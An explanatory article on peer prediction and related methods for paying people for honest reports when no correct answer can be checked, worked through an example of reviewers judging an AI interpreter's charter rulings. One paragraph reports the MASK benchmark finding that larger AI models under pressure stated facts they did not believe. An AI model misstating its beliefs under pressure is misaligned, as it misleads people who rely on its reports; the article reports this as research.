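# Peer prediction and truth elicitation without ground truth

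## Scoring a judgment that nobody can check

Peer prediction is a family of methods for rewarding judgments that nobody can check against correct answers. The organiser pays each person according to a formula that compares their report with other people's, and under certain assumptions honest reporting pays best. Economists and computer scientists call the wider problem information elicitation without verification. It arises when checking costs too much, as with millions of image labels, when the answer is decades away, as with climate forecasts, or when the only witness is the person answering. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) gives an example of the last case, a survey that asks people about their own involvement in crime. The two founding proposals are Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004)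 and Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's peer prediction method (2005). Older statistical methods, dating back to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, involve no payments and estimate the right answers from the pattern of agreement among reports.

Legal interpretation is an awkward case of the problem. Suppose an association has a founding charter that nobody may amend, and it uses an AI interpreter to rule on what the charter requires. The charter gives members a right to inspect "the accounts". A member asks for the draft accounts, and the AI interpreter rules that drafts do not count. A panel of reviewers, made up of people and perhaps AI systems, then checks the ruling against the text. Each reviewer reports either that the ruling is faithful to the charter or that it departs from it.

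The association would like to pay its reviewers for good work, but it cannot tell good work from bad. It has only their reports and no ground truth, meaning no independently established correct answer against which to check the reports.

### Honest, correct, in agreement

The word "truthful" conflates three properties of a report: honesty, correctness, and agreement. A reviewer's signal is what she privately perceives or concludes when she examines the case. Her report is honest if it matches her signal. It is correct if it matches the true answer, though legal philosophers dispute whether hard cases have one. It is in agreement if it matches the other reviewers' reports.

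A report can be honest, correct or in agreement with the other reports without having either of the other two properties. Suppose three rulings all depart from the charter. Ana reads the first carefully, sees nothing wrong and says so, while everyone else reports a departure. Her report is honest, but it is incorrect and disagrees with the others. Ben sees nothing wrong with the second, but he dislikes the outcome and reports a departure out of spite. His colleagues also miss the error and call the ruling faithful, so his report is correct but neither honest nor in agreement with theirs. Carla spots the departure in the third, guesses that the others have missed it, and reports "faithful" to match them. Her report agrees with everyone else's but is neither honest nor correct.

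The theorems in this field concern honesty, which Ana's report has. Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, define truthfulness relative to a query, which consists of a question and the response the organiser wants for each possible signal. When the question is "what did you find?", the truthful response is the signal, whether or not it matches the true state of the world. So a payment scheme that has been proven truthful could work as intended and still collect nothing but honest mistakes.

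AI systems can also be accurate without being honest, which matters if some of the reviewers are AI systems. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, complain that developers often read tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty. They asked each model a factual question several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as the model's belief. They then put the model under pressure to misstate that fact. They measured honesty by whether the model's statement matched its belief, and accuracy by whether that belief matched the known fact. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest (rank correlations of 0.87 and −0.60).

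Measuring honesty in this way requires access to the reviewer's belief, and only the accuracy score requires the correct answer. The association has access to neither. AI reviewers pose a further difficulty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true.

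### A forecast that the weather settles

We start with a case where ground truth does arrive. A meteorologist believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. How should her employer pay her so that she says 70%?

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and a scheme pays her the probability she gave to whatever happens. She expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if she reports her belief honestly, and 0.70 if she reports that rain is certain, so she can expect to earn more by exaggerating. Neyman (2024) points out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that under this scheme, a forecaster who thinks an outcome is more than 50% likely will report 100%.

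Now pay her 1 minus the squared error instead: 1 − (x − y)², where x is the probability she states and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. An honest 70% earns 0.91 in rain and 0.51 in the dry, so she expects 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. Announcing certainty still brings 0.70, and a cautious 50% brings 0.75. The general formula makes the reason plain. If her belief is p, her expected score is

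1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)².

Only the last term depends on her forecast x, and it is zero only when x equals p. Reporting any other value worsens her expected score by the square of the difference between x and p.

This is the quadratic rule, one of many proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the highest expected score for stating the probabilities she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when no other statement does equally well. The quadratic rule is strictly proper. Multiplying the score by a positive number or adding a constant does not change the incentive, so the employer can set the pay scale freely.

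The great advantage of such a rule is that the meteorologist does not have to think about anyone else. For this reason, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), which reviews more than 25 methods for the unverifiable case, ranks direct scoring above all of them whenever the truth is available. In principle, the employer only needs to check occasionally. If the employer looks up the weather on one day in ten, and the meteorologist cannot tell which days, her expected pay shrinks by a constant factor, but she still maximizes it by reporting honestly.

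Even here, the argument assumes that she cares about expected pay and not about risk. People also do not always respond to incentives as the algebra predicts. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, reviewed experiments on eliciting beliefs and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discouraged truthful reports.

### The panel in numbers

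Suppose 80% of the AI interpreter's rulings are faithful. A reviewer finds the departure in an unfaithful ruling 70% of the time and wrongly finds one in a faithful ruling 10% of the time. Suppose also that reviewers' mistakes are independent of one another, given whether the ruling is faithful.

Out of 1,000 rulings, 200 are unfaithful, and a given reviewer catches 140 of them. She also raises a false alarm on 80 of the 800 faithful rulings, so she reports a departure in 220 reviews, or 22%.

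Before she opens the file, the reviewer puts the chance that a ruling is unfaithful at 20%, which is her prior. She then uses Bayes' rule to update it on her signal, giving her a posterior. If she finds a departure, the chance rises to 140 in 220, about 64%. If she finds none, it falls to 60 in 780, about 8%. With these figures, an honest reviewer is correct on 860 rulings in 1,000. A reviewer who marks every ruling "faithful" without reading it is correct on 800, only 60 fewer.

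Her signal also changes what she expects her colleagues to find. If she has found a departure, she puts the chance that another reviewer finds one at 48% (0.64 × 0.7 + 0.36 × 0.1), and if she has found none, she puts it at 15%. Zhang and Chen call this property stochastic relevance, meaning that different signals lead to different expectations about what the others have seen. They prove that without it no payment scheme can make honest reports of signals strictly the best choice, however much the organiser knows.

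These calculations assume a common prior, meaning that every reviewer starts from the same 80%, 70% and 10% and knows that the others do too. The paper *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) reports that this assumption applies in many practical settings, and names community sensing, human computation and prediction polls. Lehmann is much more doubtful, and accepts the standard picture of one shared prior and one signal each only where participants simply relay a signal, as in data labelling or self-report surveys. The two positions are closer than they look, because reading a pollution sensor or labelling a picture mostly means relaying a signal. Interpreting a charter involves more than that, and two lawyers trained in rival schools of interpretation could easily start from different estimates of how often the AI interpreter goes wrong. The same passage could also move those estimates in different directions.

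### When no outcome ever arrives

*Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) describes the problem in general form. All participants share a prior over the possible states of the world, one of which is true. Each participant receives a signal that rules some states out, updates her beliefs, and sends the organiser a report. The organiser then pays her using a formula whose inputs are the reports and, in some schemes, the organiser's knowledge of the prior and of how signals arise, but never the true state. Participants in this model care only about their pay, which excludes Ben, who cared how the ruling came out.

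Because each reviewer's pay depends on what others report, the reviewers are playing a game. A reviewer's strategy specifies what she will report for each signal she might receive. The standard solution concept is the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each reviewer's strategy maximizes her expected pay, given her posterior and everyone else's strategies. In a truthful equilibrium, every reviewer's strategy is to report honestly.

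This guarantee is weaker than the meteorologist's. Honesty was her best strategy whatever her colleagues said, but it is Carla's only if she expects her colleagues to be honest. The same game may also have other equilibria, including some in which the reports carry no information about the rulings.

Waggoner and Chen also prove that no payment formula that uses only the reports, and no knowledge of the participants, can make honesty strictly best for every possible pattern of information. The proof needs only one expert among ignorant colleagues. Suppose one reviewer knows the charter's drafting history, which settles whether the ruling is faithful, while the others learn nothing from reading the ruling. The others' reports then follow the same pattern whether the ruling is faithful or not. Whichever report pays the expert best when she finds a departure therefore pays her equally well when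 she finds none, so she has no strict incentive to base her report on what she knows.

Any working method must therefore restrict the patterns of information it covers, or rely on an organiser who knows the prior. With such an organiser, Zhang and Chen construct a scheme that elicits honest reports of signals wherever stochastic relevance holds. Experts remain the hardest to handle, and in legal review their opinions are often the most worth having.

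Lehmann finds many proofs that these schemes have truthful equilibria but little evidence that people answer truthfully under them, and does not yet recommend the methods for science, policy or business. The main problem is complexity, because a formula cannot motivate respondents who do not understand it. Many experimenters skipped the explanation and simply assured respondents that honesty would maximise their pay, which Lehmann calls the intimidation method. It does improve accuracy, but these experiments test the effect of the assurance rather than the formula.

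One experiment in the review, by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, avoids this weakness because the researchers fully explained the rewards. Participants had to say which of two boxes of marbles was the "true" one, and could draw marbles from it as evidence by first doing an unpaid chore. Participants paid by comparison with their peers did more chores than those who received no incentive, but fewer than those who bet on the actual answer. More effort was associated with better predictions. This modestly supports the idea that paying people by peer comparison can motivate careful reading, at least in a task as clear-cut as this one. Lehmann adds that the benchmark to beat is simply asking people what they think, which often works well.

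### Getting reports and using them

Even if the association gets its reports, it still has to decide what to conclude about the ruling. Giving reviewers a reason to report honestly is called elicitation, and inferring the answer from their reports is called aggregation. Frongillo and Waggoner (2024), in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, treat the two separately and note that aggregation need not involve incentives.

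Proper scoring rules elicit honest reports when the correct answer will eventually be known. Peer prediction, the Bayesian truth serum and the multi-task mechanisms, which compare reports across many cases, try to do this without a known answer. Majority voting, averaging and latent-truth models such as Dawid and Skene's aggregate reports. Some ideas from elicitation have also been used in aggregation. Prelec and colleagues turned the idea behind the truth serum into a rule for choosing among answers, and other researchers have used peer prediction scores to identify skilled forecasters whose estimates deserve more weight.

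Errors in elicitation carry over into aggregation. If two reviewers independently find a departure, the chance that the ruling is unfaithful is 92%, based on the panel's figures. If the second reviewer copied the first, the chance remains 64%, but an aggregator who assumes independence will still calculate 92%.

The association may also want to know which reviewers are good, perhaps to decide whom to keep. A scheme can motivate honesty without revealing this. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, tested whether the payments under various mechanisms tracked the quality of each person's reports, first on simulated students grading one another's work and then on real peer-grading data. Most mechanisms from the literature did poorly against simple baselines, and those that measured quality best were highly vulnerable to strategic reporting. In some cases,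 adding a statistical model of how graders err, a tool from aggregation, to the payment formula improved both the measurement of quality and the resistance to strategic reporting.

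## Paying reviewers to agree, and paying them to predict a peer

The simplest way to pay the panel is to give two reviewers the same ruling, keep them from conferring, and award each a point if their reports match. The computer scientists Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish called this scheme output agreement and used it in the ESP Game, in which two players see the same picture and score when both type the same word. The game has collected labels for over a hundred million images.

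Paying reviewers to agree works badly for the charter panel, because a reviewer who has found a departure can earn more by not reporting it. She puts the chance that her peer has found one too at only 48%. If she expects her peer to be honest, reporting the departure earns her 0.48 points on average, while reporting "faithful" earns 0.52.

She would do even better by marking everything "faithful" without reading, because she would then match an honest peer on 780 rulings in 1,000, compared with only 772 if she read carefully and reported honestly.

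Output agreement can fail because departures are rare. With the panel's error rates, a reviewer who finds a departure can expect to earn more by reporting it only if more than about 22% of rulings are unfaithful. Output agreement would therefore stop working if the AI interpreter improved from 25% unfaithful rulings to 20%. *Peer Truth Serum* gives the general condition, which it calls self-dominating beliefs. Whatever a person observes, she must then think it the most likely observation for her peer. That is reasonable for two people counting the customers in the same restaurant at the same moment, but it is a lot to expect of a reviewer who has found a rare fault.

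### What everyone knows that everyone knows

Output agreement can collect the players' common knowledge, meaning what all of them know, all of them know that all of them know, and so on without end. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, prove that the game always has a strict equilibrium in which the players answer from this knowledge. For example, a player who recognises a woodcock types "bird", because her partner may not know the species.

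In the panel, the reviewers' findings on a ruling are never common knowledge, since a reviewer who finds a departure cannot be sure that her peer found it too. Their only common knowledge is the prior that 80% of rulings are faithful, so the answer based on it is always "faithful".

Even a fact that both reviewers know for certain can go unreported, as an example adapted from Waggoner and Chen shows. Suppose 40% of rulings are faithful to the charter, 35% depart from it subtly and 25% blatantly. Dora recognises every departure but cannot tell the subtle ones from the blatant ones. Emil notices only the blatant ones. When Dora finds a departure, there is a 58% chance that it is subtle and that Emil will call the ruling faithful, so she calls it faithful too. Emil can work this out, so when he sees a blatant departure he also says "faithful" to match her, even though both of them know that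 the ruling is wrong. Perfectly rational players who start from honest answers would reach this outcome, though Waggoner and Chen do not insist that real people reason through all these steps.

They are nonetheless fairly positive about output agreement. The organiser needs to know nothing about the participants, and they prove that no other scheme with this advantage can guarantee answers based on anything more private than common knowledge. What counts as common knowledge also depends on the participants. If every reviewer is a specialist in the charter and knows that the others are too, the scheme can elicit reports of errors that any specialist would spot, though still not one specialist's unusual insight.

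### Scoring the forecast behind the report

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) starts from the same difficulty. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a reward for agreement would lead her to hide her complaint. The paper proposes using her report to forecast the next buyer's report and paying her for the forecast's accuracy, whether or not the two reports match.

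Before the panel starts reviewing, the association calculates two forecasts of the chance that a peer will report a departure, 0.482 for a reviewer who has found one and 0.146 for a reviewer who has not. The reviewer then reads the ruling and reports "departure" or "faithful", without stating any probabilities. The association picks another reviewer of the same ruling, whose report serves as the outcome being forecast, as the weather did for the meteorologist. It takes the forecast that goes with the first reviewer's report and scores it against the second reviewer's report by the quadratic rule, 1 minus the squared error, which gives four possible payments.

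| Her report | Forecast used | Pay if the peer reports "departure" | Pay if the peer reports "faithful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Departure" | 0.482 | 0.731 | 0.768 |
| "Faithful" | 0.146 | 0.271 | 0.979 |

A reviewer who has found a departure and expects her peer to be honest can expect to earn about 0.750 (0.482 × 0.731 + 0.518 × 0.768) for reporting it, and about 0.638 (0.482 × 0.271 + 0.518 × 0.979) for reporting "faithful" instead. She would gain by switching to "faithful" if her peer also said "faithful", which is slightly more likely than not, but she would lose over twice as much if her peer reported the departure. A reviewer who has found nothing expects 0.875 for saying so and 0.763 for inventing a departure.

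The proof that honesty is a strict equilibrium takes only a few lines. Suppose the peer is honest, and let p(s) be the probability that the peer reports a departure, given that the reviewer's own signal is s. If she reports a, the association scores the forecast p(a). By the same formula as for the meteorologist, her expected score is

1 − p(s)(1 − p(s)) − (p(a) − p(s))².

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when a = s. If different signals imply different forecasts, the term lowers her expected payment whenever a differs from s, so honesty is her only best reply. The same holds for every other reviewer. In the panel, a false report lowers her expected payment by (0.482 − 0.146)², or 0.113, which is the gap between 0.750 and 0.638. Miller and colleagues prove the result for any strictly proper scoring rule and any finite number of signals.

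They also show that the organiser can motivate effort by multiplying all the payments by a large enough number, but the panel would need a very large one. A reviewer who skips the reading and says "faithful" expects 0.823 points from an honest peer, only 0.025 less than the 0.848 that an honest reader averages. If reading a ruling properly takes 50 euros' worth of her time, each point must be worth more than about 2,000 euros. The association can deduct a fixed fee to lower the average payment, but the payments would vary just as much. A reviewer who says "faithful" would get about 1,400 euros less if her peer reported a departure than if the peer agreed, and with honest reviewers that happens in 114 reviews out of 1,000.

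### What the proof takes for granted

The argument holds only if the association knows the prior and the signal probabilities, different signals imply different forecasts of the peer, and reviewers care only about their expected score.

First, the association may be wrong about what a reviewer believes. Suppose it bases its payments on the 80% figure, but one reviewer believes that the AI interpreter goes wrong in only 5% of rulings. When she finds a departure, she puts the chance that a peer reports one at 0.26. The association will score her on a prediction of 0.482 if she reports the departure and 0.146 if she doesn't. Because 0.146 is closer to what she believes, she expects to earn most by hiding every departure she finds. If she accepts the error rates, honesty remains her best reply as long as she thinks between about 7% and 62% of rulings are unfaithful. So the method tolerates a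 good deal of error in the prior, but it gives the reviewers who trust the AI interpreter most a reason to hide the departures they find.

Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes (2012), in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, object that this is circular, because past ratings give the right prior only if people rated honestly without the scheme, in which case the scheme was not needed. Witkowski and Parkes considered the need for a known prior the most significant obstacle to using the method, and knew of no practical application at the time. The association could avoid the circularity by having trusted experts examine a sample of old rulings in depth, but it would then be paying for some of the checking that peer prediction was supposed to replace.

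The condition on signals looks much safer. Miller and colleagues prove that two different signals lead to the same forecast only by coincidence. But the incentive weakens as the forecasts get closer, and they get closer as the AI interpreter improves and its faults become rarer. If only 1% of rulings were unfaithful, the two forecasts would be 0.140 and 0.102, and a false report would lower a reviewer's score by 0.0014 points instead of 0.113.

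A reviewer may also know something about her peer that her report cannot express. Miller and colleagues discuss an economist on a mixed panel who has a good idea of what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. If she is asked only for her own opinion, she may shade it to bring the organiser's forecast of their reports closer to hers. The extreme case is the yes-man, who knows both his own view and what his boss is likely to think. No scoring formula can fully separate the two. On a legal panel, people often know each other's views. If a reviewer knows that her colleague reads the word "accounts" narrowly, she can predict that colleague's report on the draft accounts without reading the ruling. Miller and colleagues suggest asking reviewers for more information, such as a separate report on how the proposal looks from each discipline. For the charter, that could mean one report for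 each school of interpretation.

A reviewer also usually has some degree of doubt, but only two reports are permitted, so she must decide how much doubt is enough to report a departure. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models impressions as numbers and examines whether people will stick to an announced cut-off between "low" and "high". Under output agreement, they generally will not. In one example, the average impression is 0 and the organiser sets the cut-off at 0.1. Someone with an impression of 0.11 should report "high", but she thinks there is only a 48% chance that her peer's impression is above the cut-off, so she reports "low". As others near the line do the same, the effective cut-off rises to perhaps 0.13, then 0.16, until everyone reports "low" about everything. Several more sophisticated mechanisms can keep a cut-off stable, but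 often only one cut-off works, and the organiser cannot choose it.

The panel's payments have a similar effect. Under the quadratic rule, a reviewer in doubt picks whichever of the two forecasts is closer to her own. If her peers' reports follow the assumed error rates, she should report a departure once she thinks the chance of one is 36%. The association may have meant "more likely than not", but its payment formula sets a lower threshold. Miller and colleagues show that when there are only two types of case, such as faithful and unfaithful, the organiser can design the categories and payments together so that honest use of the categories is an equilibrium. They leave open whether this is possible in more complex settings.

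The association can try to pay enough to outweigh the other motives of reviewers who care about more than the score, such as Ben with his spite. At 2,000 euros a point, a false report of a departure costs Ben about 225 euros on average, enough to deter him if his spite is worth less to him than that. But the association has to guess how much such motives are worth to a reviewer, and a member with a large stake in a ruling could offer a reviewer more. Risk aversion is easier to handle. Miller and colleagues propose either paying in lottery tickets, so that the score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize, or averaging a reviewer's score over several peers. Averaging would also reduce the 1,400-euro swings.

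### When the organiser does not know the prior

When reviewers' priors are unknown, a payment based only on their reports of what they found cannot always make honesty strictly the best choice. Suppose two reviewers agree on the error rates. One thinks that 20% of rulings are unfaithful and has found nothing wrong with this one. The other thinks that about 1.2% are unfaithful and has just found a departure. Both now put the chance that a peer reports a departure at 14.6%. If payment depends only on the reports, each answer has the same expected payment for both reviewers, so "faithful" cannot be strictly better for the first while "departure" is strictly better for the second. *Peer Truth Serum* proves a general version of this result for mechanisms that collect only the observation itself.

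*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways round the problem, both covered in later sections. The organiser can ask participants for the missing information, as the Bayesian truth serum does, or have each of them judge many similar cases and compare the reports across cases. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) instead looks for payments that are robust to uncertainty about both the prior and the participants' skill, though someone still has to decide how much uncertainty to allow for.

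Witkowski and Parkes ask each reviewer to state the chance that a peer will find a departure, once before she opens the ruling and again after she reads it. The association infers what she found from whether her forecast rose or fell, so it never asks her. This distinguishes the two reviewers who both ended up at 14.6%. The first came down from 22%, so she found nothing, and the second went up from 11%, so she found a departure. The association scores both forecasts by a proper rule against what the peer found, which it infers from the peer's forecasts in the same way. Since a reviewer's forecasts do not affect the outcome they are scored on, she has no reason to distort them. Reviewers can have different priors, and nobody needs to know anyone else's.

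In exchange, the method allows only two signals, and the reviewer must make her first forecast before she knows anything about the case. If she has already heard about the dispute over the draft accounts, she may have made up her mind before her first forecast, and her second will then be the same. The reviewers must also be comfortable with probabilities. Witkowski and Parkes offer a variant in which the second report is simply "departure" or "faithful", and the association shifts the first forecast up or down to match. To do this, the association needs to know a minimum difference between the forecast any reviewer would make after finding a departure and the one she would make after finding nothing. For the reviewer who expects 1.2% of rulings to be unfaithful, that difference is only about 4 percentage points, so a panel with one such member would need a very small shift, and its incentives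 would be correspondingly weak.

The peer truth serum again asks each reviewer for a single report and pays for matches, but it pays more when the matching answer is rare. The organiser publishes the share of each answer among past reports, and a match earns 1 divided by that answer's share. If 22% of the panel's past reports were departures, matching on "departure" earns 1/0.22, or 4.55, and matching on "faithful" earns 1/0.78, or 1.28. A reviewer who has found a departure expects to earn 2.19 for reporting it and 0.66 for hiding it. One who has read nothing expects exactly 1 whichever answer she gives, so guessing "faithful" no longer has an advantage.

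For honesty, it is now enough that a reviewer's observation raises the probability of the same answer from her peer by a larger factor than it raises the probability of any other answer. *Peer Truth Serum* calls this condition self-predicting. She no longer has to think that her peer probably found the same thing. In the panel, finding a departure multiplies the chance that a peer reports one by 2.19 and reduces the chance that the peer reports "faithful". Reviewers may also differ in how strongly they react to what they find, which Miller and colleagues' method does not allow.

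This requires the published shares to be close to what the reviewers believe before reading. With the panel's figures, honesty is the best reply as long as the published share of departures is between 15% and 48%. If the association has no history and starts the tally at 50–50, the payments reduce to output agreement, and a reviewer who finds a departure reports "faithful". *Peer Truth Serum* calls such misreports helpful because they push the published shares towards the true ones, and proves that under its assumptions the shares eventually converge on the truth. That may be enough for a pollution map or an opinion poll. But the association wants to know about each ruling, and a false "faithful" still leaves a member with a wrong ruling even if it improves the overall statistics.

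The evidence from applications comes from aggregate tasks like these. *Peer Truth Serum* reports simulations using real air-pollution measurements, in which accurate readings earned considerably more than invented ones, and manipulation required a majority to collude. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, a bonus for uncommon answers removed a bias that earlier tasks had created in workers' estimates. On a public forecasting platform, users randomly assigned to the serum predicted about as accurately as those in a conventional prediction market. These results are encouraging for measurements and forecasts, where there is a fact for all participants to observe or predict.

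### If everyone says "faithful"

All the payments for honesty so far have assumed an honest peer. Suppose instead that every reviewer on the panel reports "faithful" without looking. Under Miller and colleagues' method, the association scores each of them on a forecast that a peer will report a departure with probability 0.146. No peer does, so each earns 1 − 0.146², or about 0.979. A reviewer who reports a real departure gets 0.768. Always reporting "faithful" is therefore also a strict equilibrium, and it pays better than honesty, which pays 0.750 on the 22% of reviews that find a departure and 0.875 on the rest, an average of about 0.848. Lehmann likewise notes that the truthful equilibrium of peer prediction need not be the one that pays best.

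The peer truth serum has a similar equilibrium with the answers reversed. If everyone reports "departure", reviewers earn 4.55 per match until the published share of "departure" rises to reflect their reports, while honest reviewers average 1.34.

Because raters might collude, Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each reviewer's peer at random after the reports are in. They also suggest balancing the budget by deducting from each reviewer's pay the score of a colleague whose score she cannot influence. The payments then add up to zero whatever the panel does, so the reviewers cannot all gain points by saying "faithful", though they would still avoid the work of reading.

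## Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

Miller and colleagues' method works only if the organiser knows what the reviewers believed beforehand. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in *Science* in 2004, gets that information from the respondents. Each answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what percentage of respondents will choose each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted.

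Prelec designed the serum for surveys. If a researcher asks people whether they cheat on their taxes, the correct answer differs from person to person, and only the respondent knows it. The formula also applies to a question with one correct answer for everybody, such as whether a ruling departs from the charter.

Each respondent receives two scores. The information score depends on her answer:

log (actual share of respondents who gave her answer ÷ geometric mean of the forecasts of that share)

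The geometric mean of *n* forecasts is the *n*th root of their product. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (Carvalho and Larson, 2011) gives the example of an answer that 50% of people choose. With natural logarithms, the answer scores 0.69 if the geometric mean of the forecasts is 25%, and −0.41 if it is 75%.

To calculate the prediction score, the organiser multiplies the actual share of each possible answer by log (her forecast ÷ actual share) and adds up the results. A perfect forecast scores zero and any other forecast scores less, so she gets the best expected score by reporting what she really predicts. The organiser multiplies this score by a chosen weight and adds it to the information score. With a weight of 1, the totals of all respondents add up to zero.

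In a harder version of the panel's task, the departures are subtle, and only 45% of reviewers detect a real one. As before, 20% of rulings are unfaithful, and a reviewer wrongly finds a departure in 10% of faithful ones. The panel is very large. A reviewer who finds a departure thinks there is a 53% chance that the ruling is unfaithful, so she forecasts that 29% of the panel will report a departure (0.53 × 45% + 0.47 × 10%). A reviewer who finds nothing puts the chance at 13% and forecasts 15%. If everyone is honest, the information scores are as follows.

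| Ruling | Share reporting "departure" | Geometric mean of forecasts | Score for "departure" | Score for "faithful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 45% | 19.8% | +0.82 | −0.36 |
| Faithful | 10% | 15.6% | −0.45 | +0.07 |

A reviewer who has found a departure can expect a score of +0.22 for reporting it and −0.16 for hiding it. One who has found nothing can expect +0.01 for saying so and −0.28 for inventing a departure. Both do best by being honest, even though the first expects 71% of her colleagues to disagree with her. Under output agreement, she would have a higher expected score for hiding the departure.

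### Why one's own answer looks surprisingly common

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) explains the incentive with a survey question about exaggerating tax deductions. People who exaggerate tend to think exaggeration is more common than honest taxpayers think it is, and both groups know this. An exaggerator therefore expects honest taxpayers to pull the average forecast of "yes" answers below her own. Since she believes her own forecast, she expects "yes" to be more common than the group forecasts. For the same reason, an honest taxpayer expects "no" to be more common than the group forecasts.

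The same is true of the panel. A reviewer who has found a departure expects 29% of the panel to report one but the average forecast to be only about 19%, because most of her colleagues will have found nothing and will forecast a lower share. A reviewer who has found nothing expects 85% to report "faithful" and the average forecast for that answer to be 83%, a small gap that still favours her honest answer.

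The Bayesian truth serum depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Psychologists have documented this tendency since 1977, when Ross, Greene and House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Those who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be. Psychologists called this the false consensus effect and at first considered it an egocentric error. Robyn Dawes later argued that it is rational, because one's own opinion is a sample of one from the population. Weaver and Prelec note that researchers still disagree about whether people give this sample the right weight. In one experiment, participants often gave their own choice less weight than the choices of random strangers. The serum still works if people get the weight somewhat wrong, as long as those who hold an opinion give higher estimates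 of its popularity than those who do not.

Prelec proved that, under his assumptions, honest answers and forecasts form a strict equilibrium. He also proved that at a weight of 1, honest respondents' total scores rank them by the probability they gave to the pattern of answers that occurred. On an unfaithful ruling, reviewers who find the departure score 0.76 in total and the others score −0.62, so the scores might also help the association identify good reviewers. *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) describes some evidence for this from a US election survey, in which the fifth of respondents with the lowest serum scores were poor at predicting their own votes.

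### Large groups, shared priors and ways round them

The theorem shares most of its assumptions with peer prediction, including a common prior. It also needs a group so large that no single report noticeably changes each answer's share, which Carvalho and Larson consider by far the most demanding requirement.

Weaver and Prelec themselves question the common prior, because they doubt that people have any belief about a population that their own opinion has not already influenced. The theory implies that everyone who gives the same answer also makes the same forecast, but in practice their forecasts vary considerably. An organiser could check this in the data from any study that uses the serum, but Lehmann found no study that reported doing so.

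Legal panels are usually small. On a panel of five, each report moves the shares by 20 percentage points, and if nobody chooses an answer, the formula requires the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. Carvalho and Larson avoid the zero by moving all shares and forecasts slightly towards the middle, but each report in a small group still has a large effect on the shares.

Witkowski and Parkes solved the problem for questions with two answers and at least three respondents. Their version shifts a second reviewer's forecast up if the first reviewer reports a departure, or down by the same amount if she reports "faithful". It then scores the shifted forecast against a third reviewer's report by the quadratic rule. Suppose the second reviewer found nothing and forecast a 14.6% chance that another reviewer would report a departure. The forecast becomes 29.2% if the first reviewer reports a departure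 and 0% if she reports "faithful". If she has found a departure, and takes into account that her colleague has not, she puts the chance that the third reviewer reports one at 24%, which is closer to 29.2%. If she has found nothing, she puts it at 13%, which is closer to 0%. In both cases she expects a better score from reporting honestly, because an honest report shifts the forecast in the direction of her own estimate. Radanovic and Faltings extended the serum to small groups with more than two possible answers, and later dropped the assumption of a common prior in a version that penalises people who give the same answer but make different forecasts.

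Other researchers have tried to make the idea easier to understand. In Aurélien Baillon's Bayesian market, people bet instead of forecasting. The association could offer each reviewer an asset, priced at 20%, that pays out the share of reviewers who buy it. Reviewers who have found a departure expect 29% to buy, so they buy, while the others expect 15% and sell. Lehmann reports mixed results. In one trial, a Bayesian market made no difference to truthful reporting. In another, a closely related betting scheme raised admissions of breaking infection-control guidance by 10%, though participants said they understood the task less well.

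Choice matching, which Prelec helped to design, adds a second question whose answer the organiser can check. Each respondent's pay depends on her own accuracy on that question and on the average accuracy of everyone who gave the same answer as her to the uncheckable one. Honest answers earn more if people who agree on one question also tend to agree on the other. Zawojska and Krawczyk tried this in Warsaw, pairing a question about paying for solar panels with one about spending money on reforestation. Only 54% of the people they surveyed about the link thought that support for one went with support for the other, and 25% expected the reverse, so the scheme could have rewarded that 25% for a false answer.

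### Experiments with paid honesty

Weaver and Prelec gave 133 people a list of 72 names and terms from fields such as art, philosophy and the life sciences, and asked which ones they recognised. The researchers had invented 24 of the items so that they could detect untruthful answers. The top-scoring third of the serum group won $25 each, as did a random third of the control group. Some members of each group could also earn 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie.

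Without the serum, the 10-cent offer led people to claim more items, both real and invented. With it, participants claimed about as many real items as the control group and fewer invented ones, whether or not they had the 10-cent offer. They also spent longer on the survey, 7 minutes 23 seconds against 6 minutes 28 seconds. The scoring formula heavily penalised people for claiming invented items, although it had no information about which items were invented. In another experiment, the serum reduced false claims by more than a signed oath of honesty did.

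Weaver and Prelec also asked people how much of their earnings they would donate to a public good. People who knew the question was hypothetical offered 77%, or 47% under the serum, while those who had to pay gave 44%. Barrage and Lee found a smaller effect when students voted on whether to donate. In a hypothetical vote, 81% were in favour, compared with 66% in a hypothetical vote with the serum and 40% in a real one. The serum made only women and inexperienced participants more honest, and a simple warning about the bias worked just as well.

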